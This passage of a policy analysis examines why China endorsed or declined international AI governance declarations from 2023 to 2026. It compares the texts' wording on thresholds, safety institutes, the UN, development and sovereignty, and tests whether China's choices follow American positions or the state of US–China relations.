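Within about two weeks in February 2026, China and the United States both did not endorse a military AI text and both endorsed the civilian one from New Delhi. Whatever their reasons, neither government was following a general rule of accepting or rejecting non-binding AI declarations.

### The United Nations

At the UN, China has supported all the main civilian AI texts, including one that the United States wrote. The General Assembly adopted that resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it.

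The resolution is more demanding than its title suggests. In it, member states call on each other to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. They also encourage testing systems for risks before deployment, with methods that work across borders. The resolution doesn't set capability thresholds or establish a way to check compliance. It would have passed without China's co-sponsorship, so China's choice to co-sponsor it suggests that China doesn't object to all international language on testing. Yet two months later, China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul.

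Other parts of the resolution suited Beijing better. It is largely about sustainable development and helping poorer countries gain access to AI, and it recognises that approaches to governance differ between countries. China was also supporting a text at the UN, the one organisation to which every state belongs, regardless of who had written the first draft.

China then led its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. It covers training, infrastructure and knowledge exchange, especially for developing countries. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's complaints about export controls but doesn't name any country.

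The White House's account of the Lima meeting says the two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and presents this as something to build on. China may therefore have supported the American resolution in March partly in exchange for American support for its own in July, or at least in the hope of it. If so, its support is slightly weaker evidence of what Beijing thought of the American wording. The co-sponsorships also show that China and the United States were cooperating on AI texts in the months before and after the Seoul ministers' meeting, so a general breakdown in relations is not a good explanation for China's absence there.

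In September 2024 member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose anything on a state. The General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other participants, with the first in Geneva in 2026 and the second planned for New York in 2027.

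The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. The Associated Press reported a vote of 117 to 2, with China in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation called the panel an overreach by the UN. China voted with a large majority that included most American allies, so its vote needs no special explanation.

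China backed the UN panel in the same month it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves out the UN.

Chinese officials have continued to promote the UN. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 15 September 2026 that China always supports the UN as the "main channel" of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He was answering a question about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development. Guo agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards to stop it from getting out of control, and mentioned that China had published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. He did not say whether China would support a slowdown. The rest of his answer kept to the themes of the 2023 Initiative.

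### The G20 ministers' statement

The United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The meeting ended with a consensus statement, according to the title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had agreed and that it had been "an enormous amount of work", according to Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

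The statement includes the Carolina principles, which concern emerging technologies, not only AI. Under these principles, governments should fund basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage people to adopt technology they can trust. They should rely on existing sector rules where appropriate and regulate only what is really new. Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February, said that governments could apply the principles "within any legal system".

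China accepted this. Vice-Minister of Commerce Jiang Chenghua attended, spoke in the trade discussions and met the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). He asked for open-source AI and a fair, non-discriminatory system of global standards, set mainly through the UN. Yicai reports that the meeting issued a joint statement to prepare for the leaders' summit in December, and mentions no reservation.

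The case resembles New Delhi. A Chinese vice-minister argued for the UN in his speech, and China agreed to a text that American officials were happy to present as their own. The principles call for light regulation and leave each country's legal system alone, so they would have required little of Beijing. They are also about innovation, which China wants as much as the United States does.

However, agreeing to a G20 statement differs slightly from adding a name to an AI summit declaration. The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block a joint statement and leave the host to issue a summary in its own name. China could have refused only by blocking the statement for everyone. That gave it more influence over the wording than it had at the AI summits, but also made a refusal more conspicuous. Lutnick's remark about the work involved suggests that some members used this influence, though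 he didn't say which.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting produced a declaration on frontier AI, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It deals directly with severe risks from advanced models, unlike the statement China endorsed in Paris the year before.

Two accounts of the signatories differ, but neither includes China or a Chinese company. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' online copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which makes nine. The longer list is probably better, since it comes from a government that signed. The accounts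 also differ slightly on the companies, but both include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Call has more practical content than any of the civilian summit declarations. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. The risks include cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to build in shutdown mechanisms that work even during training, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories expect the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to do much of the technical work. This is the new name of the network of AI safety institutes that leaders launched in Seoul without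 China.

The text is softer in places than this list suggests. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories only explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. Stanciuc points out that the Call contains no shared risk limits, so it has no threshold-style commitment like the one in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Call contains little about developing countries apart from wishes to make AI "widely available to all" and evaluation methods more accessible across regions. The UN appears once, in a reference to a Security Council meeting in September.

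Stanciuc reports only that China did not sign. A Chinese refusal of such a text would be very informative, but nothing published establishes that China refused, and neither France nor China appears to have said whether Beijing was invited. Three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the guests as practitioners, researchers and people from industry, with an emphasis on European specialists.

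Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part although the United States didn't sign, so France evidently did not restrict the meeting to governments that were certain to endorse the text. France could have invited China on the same terms or excluded it, as Britain had excluded it from the testing agreement at Bletchley. Only nine governments were on the list, so China's absence needs no special explanation.

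For now, China's absence from the Paris Call counts as non-endorsement. A guest list from the Élysée or a remark by the Chinese foreign ministry could show that China refused to endorse it. A refusal would be the best evidence since Seoul that Beijing avoids detailed commitments on frontier models.

### The organization that China is building

China's choices about its own institutions are easier to interpret than its answers to other governments' drafts, because it sets the terms of those institutions itself. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and the first countries signed up a year later. On 26 October 2026, Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join and to explore new ways of cooperating on capacity-building, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*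 (2026). He was answering a question about a Chinese progress report on capacity-building, and he also called AI a "litmus test" for whether global governance works.

Officials present the organization mainly as a way to spread AI to countries that lack it, which distinguishes it from the network of safety institutes. Any country may apply to join, at least according to the official invitation, which is consistent with China's opposition to exclusive groups. The organization also lets China be the founder and host rather than a latecomer to a network that others designed.

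The organization is not part of the UN, though, which weakens any claim that Beijing objects in principle to AI institutions outside the UN. An American or European official could cite the organization in defence of the safety institutes.

Washington has apparently begun to treat joining such bodies as choosing a side. In August 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an American plan to write to the signatories of a joint declaration on an AI opportunities partnership, telling them that they could not also join duplicate initiatives. Spokesman Lin Jian replied that every country has the right to choose its partners and that China opposes confrontation between camps, according to Xinhua's *La Chine s'oppose à toute confrontation entre camps sur l'IA* (2026). The report does not name the duplicate initiatives, but the Chinese organization is the obvious candidate. If this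 competition continues, both governments may care more about which countries join their own institutions than about which ones sign a summit declaration.

### How comparable the cases are

The REAIM texts have the same form as the civilian declarations, but their subject is so different that China may have different reasons for giving a similar answer. Civilian declarations mostly concern what companies should do and how governments might supervise them. A military text concerns what a state's own armed forces may do, and the defence ministry will have a say in whether to endorse it. Secrecy also matters more, because information about the oversight of weapons could help an enemy, while information about a chatbot's safety tests could embarrass a company.

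China's refusals of the Blueprint and the Seoul Ministerial Statement therefore can't be treated as two trials of the same experiment. Comparing the two REAIM texts is safer because they share a subject. China accepted the general text and turned down the more detailed one that followed. But the texts were 19 months apart, and the location, the co-hosts and relations among the great powers also changed.

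The UN cases have the opposite weakness, because their subject is close to that of the summits but their procedure differs. The resolutions of March 2024 and August 2025 expressly exclude military uses, so they cover only civilian AI. When the General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, a government that does nothing joins the consensus, whereas at an AI summit it is left off the list of endorsers. If China were distracted or undecided, it would therefore look supportive at the UN and uncooperative at the Seoul summit.

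Co-sponsorship is a better comparison with endorsement, because a state has to ask for it. China co-sponsored the American resolution in March 2024, but after months of negotiations among all members of the UN, where it has a large permanent mission and many friendly governments. It may also have wanted support for its own resolution in return. A summit host can offer much less time for negotiation and no such exchange.

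The cases are also not independent of each other, so the nine further texts provide fewer than nine separate tests. The Paris statement of 2025 cites UN resolutions that China had already supported, and the Paris Call cites the safety pledge that companies made in Seoul. A government that has accepted a phrase in one forum will find it easier to accept again, and one that has stayed out of a network has a continuing reason to avoid texts that rely on that network.

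## Does the wording explain the choices?

China has had the chance to endorse four civilian declarations: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. If wording explains China's choices, the Seoul text should differ from the other three in some way that Beijing had reason to care about. The table below compares the texts on six features, with the rule for each in the second column. It uses the UK government's copy of the Bletchley text, the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit, the Paris statement reproduced by the Digital Watch Observatory, a digital policy website, and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

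| Feature | What counts | Bletchley (endorsed) | Seoul ministers (not endorsed) | Paris (endorsed) | New Delhi (endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-centred language | Names the UN, its resolutions or its bodies as a basis or venue for AI governance | No | Slight | Yes | No |
| Development language | Mentions access to AI, capacity-building or the needs of developing countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
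| Human rights | Uses the phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sovereignty | Uses the word, or lets governments follow their own laws, circumstances or strategies | Yes, without the word | Slight | Yes, without the word | Yes, with the word |
| Threshold-style commitment | Promises to define the level of capability or risk at which a model is severely dangerous without safeguards | No | Yes | No | No |
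| Cooperation among safety institutes | Plans joint work by government-backed bodies that test advanced models | No | Yes | No | No |

The two "slight" entries are judgement calls. The Seoul ministers cite Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, and "stress the importance of multilateral discussion", but they name no UN body or process that would govern AI, so a stricter coder would write "no". On sovereignty, the Seoul text mentions domestic frameworks and each state's legal obligations only in passing, whereas the Bletchley text states explicitly that national approaches may differ.

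A feature is necessary for endorsement if China never endorses a text without it, and sufficient if China always endorses a text that has it. The same tests apply to the absence of wording that might deter China, such as a promise on thresholds.

### UN-centred and development language

China has endorsed declarations without UN-centred language. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the UN, and the Bletchley Declaration's only link to it is the Sustainable Development Goals. The Seoul statement, which China didn't endorse, cites Resolution 1540, a UN resolution on weapons. If that citation counts as UN-centred language, then such language isn't enough to secure China's endorsement. Otherwise, Paris is the only one of the four texts with such language, and a single endorsement can't establish a rule. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the UN references made the Paris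 statement more attractive to China.

All four texts include development language, which is consistent with the idea that Beijing requires it. But a host that wants signatures from Africa and Asia will include some whatever China thinks, so the idea has never really been tested. Development language is clearly not enough to secure China's endorsement, because China did not endorse the Seoul text, which included it.

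China endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations but not the Seoul ministers' statement, even though Seoul had the strongest wording on development of the three. The Seoul ministers said they were "committed to" promoting AI education, including through capacity-building, while the Bletchley signatories only welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries. The New Delhi text is about access for "all countries" and never mentions developing countries as a group.

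### Human rights and sovereignty

China endorsed two texts that mention human rights and one that doesn't, so its endorsement requires neither the inclusion nor the omission of such wording. The reference to international human rights law in the Seoul ministers' text doesn't distinguish it from the Paris statement, which also refers to that law.

Sovereignty is a more promising explanation. China can't require the word itself, because only the New Delhi declaration uses it. But all three declarations that China endorsed clearly leave governments room to choose their own approach, while the Seoul declaration, which it didn't endorse, leaves less. China's Global AI Governance Initiative demands respect for national differences, so Beijing had reason to notice this contrast.

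The pattern is weak because it would disappear if Seoul alone were recoded as "yes". A reader who didn't know how China had answered might well code it that way, because the ministers promised to manage risks "in our respective jurisdictions" and left the rules to each government.

### What only the Seoul text contains

China endorsed every text except the one that included thresholds and cooperation among safety institutes.

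That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pattern could easily arise by chance. If each entry in the table were decided by a coin toss, any one row would have a one-in-eight chance of separating Seoul from the other three texts, and at least one of the six rows would do so about 55% of the time. The Seoul ministers also encouraged the use of low-power AI chips, which the other declarations don't mention. Low-power chips therefore set Seoul apart just as thresholds do, but they are unlikely to have kept China away. Thresholds and institutes are more plausible explanations only because there are independent reasons to think Beijing might dislike them.

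The four cases can't separate the two either, because none of their texts has one without the other. The Paris Call of November 2026 comes close, but no public record shows whether France invited China to sign it.

The idea that China endorses general texts and avoids specific ones has much the same problem. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, noted that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that signing let Beijing stay in the international discussions. The Paris and New Delhi texts were similarly undemanding. Only the Seoul text gave governments a frontier AI task with a target date, and that task was to work on thresholds. So the table can't show whether Beijing was avoiding specific promises in general or this one in particular. China might have signed an equally specific promise, such as one to train officials in poorer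 countries by a set date, but none of the four texts contains one.

### Why thresholds might deter Beijing

How clear a threshold is depends on the test used to measure it. xAI, the American company that develops the Grok models, has published some of the few numerical examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the company aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI developed its own biology and chemistry questions with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Changing the questions or the required score would change which models fail.

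Whoever writes the test has considerable influence over whose models count as dangerous. In May 2024, the obvious candidates to write it were American and British companies and their governments' new institutes. The ministers' target date left a latecomer too little time to build comparable expertise, so Beijing could reasonably have expected others to write the definitions.

Companies did most of the later work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how developers published frameworks with their own capability thresholds after Seoul. It also finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with biological weapons, still lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. China would probably have given up little by signing, but it couldn't have known that at the time.

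China's fear of definitions written by others can also be a reason to sign. Sheehan reports that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance, and a government with that worry might prefer to help write the thresholds.

Outside evaluation is a more practical concern. The Seoul ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries. "External" seems to mean independent of the developer, and the text does not require a foreign evaluator, so a Chinese laboratory could have tested Chinese models. But the planned cooperation on testing might eventually have led foreign experts to ask whether the Chinese tests were good enough. A bad result could have embarrassed a Chinese company or given Washington another argument for export controls.

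The Asia Society considered the American-Chinese dialogue on AI safety planned for 2026 vulnerable to similar concerns over "intent, access, verification, security, and relative advantage". The Seoul plan was much milder than bilateral inspection, but a cautious ministry could have seen it as a step toward it.

China also had no safety institute in May 2024. Sheehan found that by August Beijing had still made no official statement about creating one, and that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified government-linked institutions that did similar work to the British and American institutes, but China had no agreed representative.

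The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members. China was not one of them, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Observers privately suggested that Beijing might have been slow to set up an institute, that the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials might have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina couldn't establish which explanation was right. Kenya was a member, so the network was not limited to rich countries or countries with frontier developers.

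China's lack of an AI safety institute can only partly explain why it did not endorse the Seoul statement. Most endorsers had no institute either, although they also had fewer frontier AI companies to test.

### What Chinese companies promised

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, accepted thresholds the day before the ministers met. Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, joined 15 other developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks and to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists recommending red lines for frontier AI, as Sheehan notes.

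Zhipu would probably not have signed if Beijing had seen thresholds as a hostile idea. Its signature is weaker evidence that Beijing was enthusiastic about them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. The pledge also lets each company choose its own thresholds, so signing did not give anyone else the power to define what was dangerous.

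None of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise by the autumn of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also calls compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for three of the eight companies it compared. The column headings in its companion table, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), indicate that these were DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

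In November 2026, three people from Z.ai and five from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download and modify. It may be a late response to the Seoul pledge, for which the UK Government had expected frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

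#### The Chinese version of the pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium under the guidance of China's industry ministry, led the effort. Singer compared these commitments with the Seoul ones and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. In both, companies promise to search their models for severe threats, be open about the models' capabilities and limitations, and assign people to work on safety. The Chinese version includes more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models.

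However, it leaves out the focus on red lines, which was the core of the Seoul pledge. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown hurt its technology industry.

This is probably the best evidence that the reluctance is about thresholds themselves. The alliance was writing for Chinese companies, with no foreign government involved, and could have chosen any limits. But it had reason to be careful. According to Singer, its 2019 and 2020 recommendations later became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary red line might also have become mandatory.

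Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round.

### A counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a safety network that Chinese institutions presented in Paris in February 2025, bears more directly on cooperation among institutes. It brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its representatives called it China's version of an AI safety institute, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

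The comparison gives CnAISDA too much credit. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and there was no sign that it would test models itself. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a loose network with no secretariat and suggests this may mean Beijing has not settled its approach. CnAISDA clearly has some government support, which an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed, according to AI Frontiers.

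Even a weak Chinese network is hard to reconcile with hostility to safety institutes as such, because Beijing would then have had no reason to let prominent scientists and a former vice foreign minister present it at a summit. Its creation fits better with the view that in 2024 China disliked being outside the international network or had nobody to send. Debate inside China was already moving towards having an institute soon after Seoul. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were enthusiastic about the idea, and in July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety.

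CnAISDA's launch document also seems to endorse thresholds, but only in its English version. Singer and colleagues reproduce the document in both languages. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions support scientific consensus on red lines.

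A translator may have added the word. But the network's name also changes with the audience, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese. The English phrase is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has accepted thresholds. The document is more consistent about who should be in charge. In both languages, the UN is the central platform for consultations, and safety institutes from different countries have an active role.

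### Official risk frameworks

Chinese standard-setters have been classifying AI risks at home since soon after the Seoul summit. In September 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a set of principles and countermeasures, not a law.

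The second version, from September 2025, comes much closer to the concerns of the Seoul ministers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes warnings that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. The proposed safeguards include removing sensitive material from training data and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

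The framework also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for such grading. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level, with regulators in each sector left to adapt it, so it is not yet a threshold in the Seoul sense. But grading requires regulators to decide where one grade ends and the next begins, and Beijing evidently accepts that kind of decision when its own committee runs the process.

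Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. That makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a summit speech. It also means nobody should read it as an offer to negotiate. In their view, the framework lets China lead by example without preparing for any specific international agreement.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further and set red lines. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results for seven areas of risk and places models in green, yellow or red zones. No model crossed a red line. None reached the yellow zone for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached it for persuasion and manipulation.

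The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from the British safety institute, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese researchers were willing to work with British methods once they could set the limits themselves. Separately, Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to search models for weaknesses, so a foreign government's involvement in testing was not ruled out either. But these were choices by laboratories and involved no promise by the Chinese state.

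#### The 2026 World AI Conference

The government's most prominent recent statement on the subject is the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), held in Shanghai in July 2026. Because China was the host, it is good evidence of what Beijing is willing to say. The statement describes frontier AI as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It calls on leading companies to conduct research "with prudence", give language models the "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. It also supports risk warnings, management by tier and category, and permanent human control.

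This is much more direct than the New Delhi Declaration, which China had endorsed five months earlier and which doesn't mention frontier AI. China's acceptance of that omission therefore doesn't show that it lacked interest in the subject.

The Shanghai statement still doesn't go as far as the ministers' promises in Seoul. It contains no definition of severe risk, no request for governments to define it, and no call for outside evaluation. The word "thresholds" appears once, meaning barriers, in a passage about lowering the costs and thresholds of international cooperation. Under the statement, the UN should have the central role in global governance, and countries should recognise each other's standards. Mutual recognition would let China keep its own tests and ask other governments to accept the results.

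### Is the objection to thresholds or to who sets them?

If Beijing objects only to foreign control, it should be comfortable setting its own thresholds. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines and the planned grading standard fit this explanation. So does China's decision to co-sponsor the American UN resolution of March 2024, which encouraged testing before deployment but gave China as much of a role as any other country.

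The December 2024 commitments and the Shanghai conference statement don't fit the explanation that China avoids thresholds because foreigners would control them. Foreign control was not an obstacle in either text, yet both lack thresholds. China could have written its own thresholds into the Shanghai statement and put the UN in charge of them. Beijing seems willing to let scientists define red lines and let officials sort risks into categories, but it hasn't publicly committed to a point at which a model is too dangerous to release.

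Dislike of hard limits and concern over who sets the thresholds probably both played a part in Seoul, but the second seems more important for an international text. A general dislike of hard limits can explain why Beijing would avoid a firm promise, but the ministers were only planning to identify thresholds, and Chinese officials were willing to begin similar work about 16 months later. In Seoul, they could not get control over the process or an established place among the institutes that would do much of the testing.

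But most of this evidence dates from after May 2024. Although Zhipu's pledge and the scientists' statement in Beijing came before the ministers met, the domestic commitments, CnAISDA and both official frameworks came later. Beijing may have changed its mind as Chinese models improved and Chinese researchers began to document their risks. If so, the later evidence shows that it might now accept a text it wasn't ready for in Seoul. The standard TC260 set out to draft could provide firmer evidence. If it sets a grade at which developers must hold a model back, Beijing will have accepted a threshold in its own rules, and an objection to thresholds in principle will be much harder to defend.

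## Does signalling toward Washington explain the choices?

China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, which the United States endorsed, but nine months later it signed the Paris statement, which the United States declined. These choices look like a message to Washington, but "signalling" can mean at least three things, and each leads to a different prediction.

- Contrast: China endorses a text because the United States has stayed out, which makes Beijing look like the more responsible power. This predicts that China will endorse when Washington is absent. It predicts nothing about texts that Washington signs.
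- Resistance: China refuses what Washington sponsors. This predicts that China will stay off texts that the United States wrote, hosted or strongly backed.
- Calm: China endorses when relations with the United States are good and holds back when they are bad, whatever Washington's own answer is.

### Seven texts side by side

Seven texts allow a fair comparison because both governments could have endorsed each one and neither hosted the summits. Four are the civilian declarations, and three come from the REAIM summits on military AI.

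| Text | Date | United States | China | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| REAIM, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | No |
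| REAIM, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Yes |

A rule that China does the opposite of Washington correctly predicts three of China's seven choices, and a rule that it does the same predicts four. Neither does better than guessing that China always endorses, which also predicts four.

The United States endorsed five of the seven texts and China endorsed four. If each government had decided independently at those rates, their answers would be expected to match about 53% of the time (5/7 × 4/7 for both endorsing, plus 2/7 × 3/7 for neither), or on 3.7 of the seven texts. They actually matched on four, which is close to what independent decisions would produce, but seven cases are far too few to rule out some influence.

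In 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, the United States endorsed all four texts, while China endorsed only the first two. Washington's answer never changed, so it can't explain why Beijing's did. Something else must have changed, such as relations between the two countries or the texts themselves, which had become more demanding.

### When the United States stays out

Only the Paris and A Coruña summits can test the contrast claim, and their results conflict. China endorsed the Paris declaration but not the A Coruña document, which RSIS describes as the first REAIM outcome document that neither China nor the United States supported.

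The A Coruña summit gave China a good opportunity to embarrass Washington, but China, like the United States, did not endorse the text on responsible warfare. The endorsers listed by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. China could have joined many of America's closest allies while the United States stood aside, at a time when those alliances were already under strain.

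There are two reasonable replies to this. Beijing may not have known in time that Washington would decline. And promises about a country's own armed forces are more constraining than promises about access to AI, so the propaganda value may not have been enough to justify signing. But the second reply gives up most of the claim that signalling explains China's choices. If China takes advantage of an American absence only when it already finds the text acceptable, its decision depends mainly on the text, and the absence is an added benefit.

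### Texts that Washington backs

Whether the resistance claim holds depends largely on what counts as sponsorship. If endorsing a text is enough, the claim implies that China would refuse all five texts the United States endorsed, but China refused only two of them.

A stricter definition would count only texts that American officials wrote or that came from meetings they hosted. None of the seven qualifies, but the wider record has a few. China co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN in March 2024 and agreed to the G20 ministers' statement in North Carolina in September 2026, but it did not join the American framework on military AI. The results are mixed, and the one refusal concerns weapons, where Beijing has generally been more cautious.

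The two Seoul texts were not American projects either, since South Korea hosted both meetings, with different partners. Besides China, roughly 30 countries did not sign the military Blueprint in September 2024, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*. It would be hard to attribute every missing signature to resistance to the United States.

Beijing has agreed to talk about AI even when American officials described the talks as a way to spread American rules. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then take them to the world (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue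 on AI. Agreeing to talk is much less than endorsing a text, but Bessent's remark would have given a government determined to resist American sponsorship a good excuse to delay.

### Does China endorse when relations are calm?

Checking the claim about calm relations requires dated events from before or around each summit. Most of the events below are well known, but the labels in the third column are judgements, and another reader might change one or two.

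| Text | Events nearby | Relations | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | United States shoots down a Chinese balloon on 4 February; its secretary of state postpones a trip to Beijing | Tense | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | New American chip controls on 17 October; Xi meets Biden on 15 November | Mixed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva and new American tariffs, both on 14 May | Mixed | Did not endorse |
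| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Xi receives the American national security adviser on 29 August | Fairly calm | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | New American tariffs on 4 February; Chinese tariffs in reply on 10 February | Tense | Endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Trade truce in force since autumn 2025 | Fairly calm | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The same truce | Fairly calm | Endorsed |

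The claim fits only one of the five cases that are not mixed, New Delhi. In the other four, China endorsed twice when relations were tense and held back twice when they were fairly calm. If we count Bletchley as calm and the Seoul ministers' session as tense, both mixed cases also fit, but the total is only three of seven.

#### Autumn 2023

Bletchley is the case that best fits a thaw with Washington. The new chip controls closed gaps in the previous year's rules and stopped Nvidia, the American chipmaker, from selling China the chips it had designed to comply with those rules. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, with its complaint about "unilateral coercive measures", the next day, but China had surely finished writing it before the controls came out. Nine days after the controls, Britain confirmed that China would attend the summit. On the same day, China's foreign minister,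 Wang Yi, began a visit to Washington to prepare for Xi's meeting with Biden.

China was mending relations with the United States when it signed at Bletchley, and a refusal would have been awkward before the meeting. This may have contributed to its decision to sign. But China attended even though the controls restricted the technology that the summit was about.

#### May 2024

The Geneva talks, which carried out an agreement Xi and Biden had reached in November, took place eight days before the ministers met in Seoul. Fudan University calls the talks in-depth, professional and constructive, but Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls them "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He says each side arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

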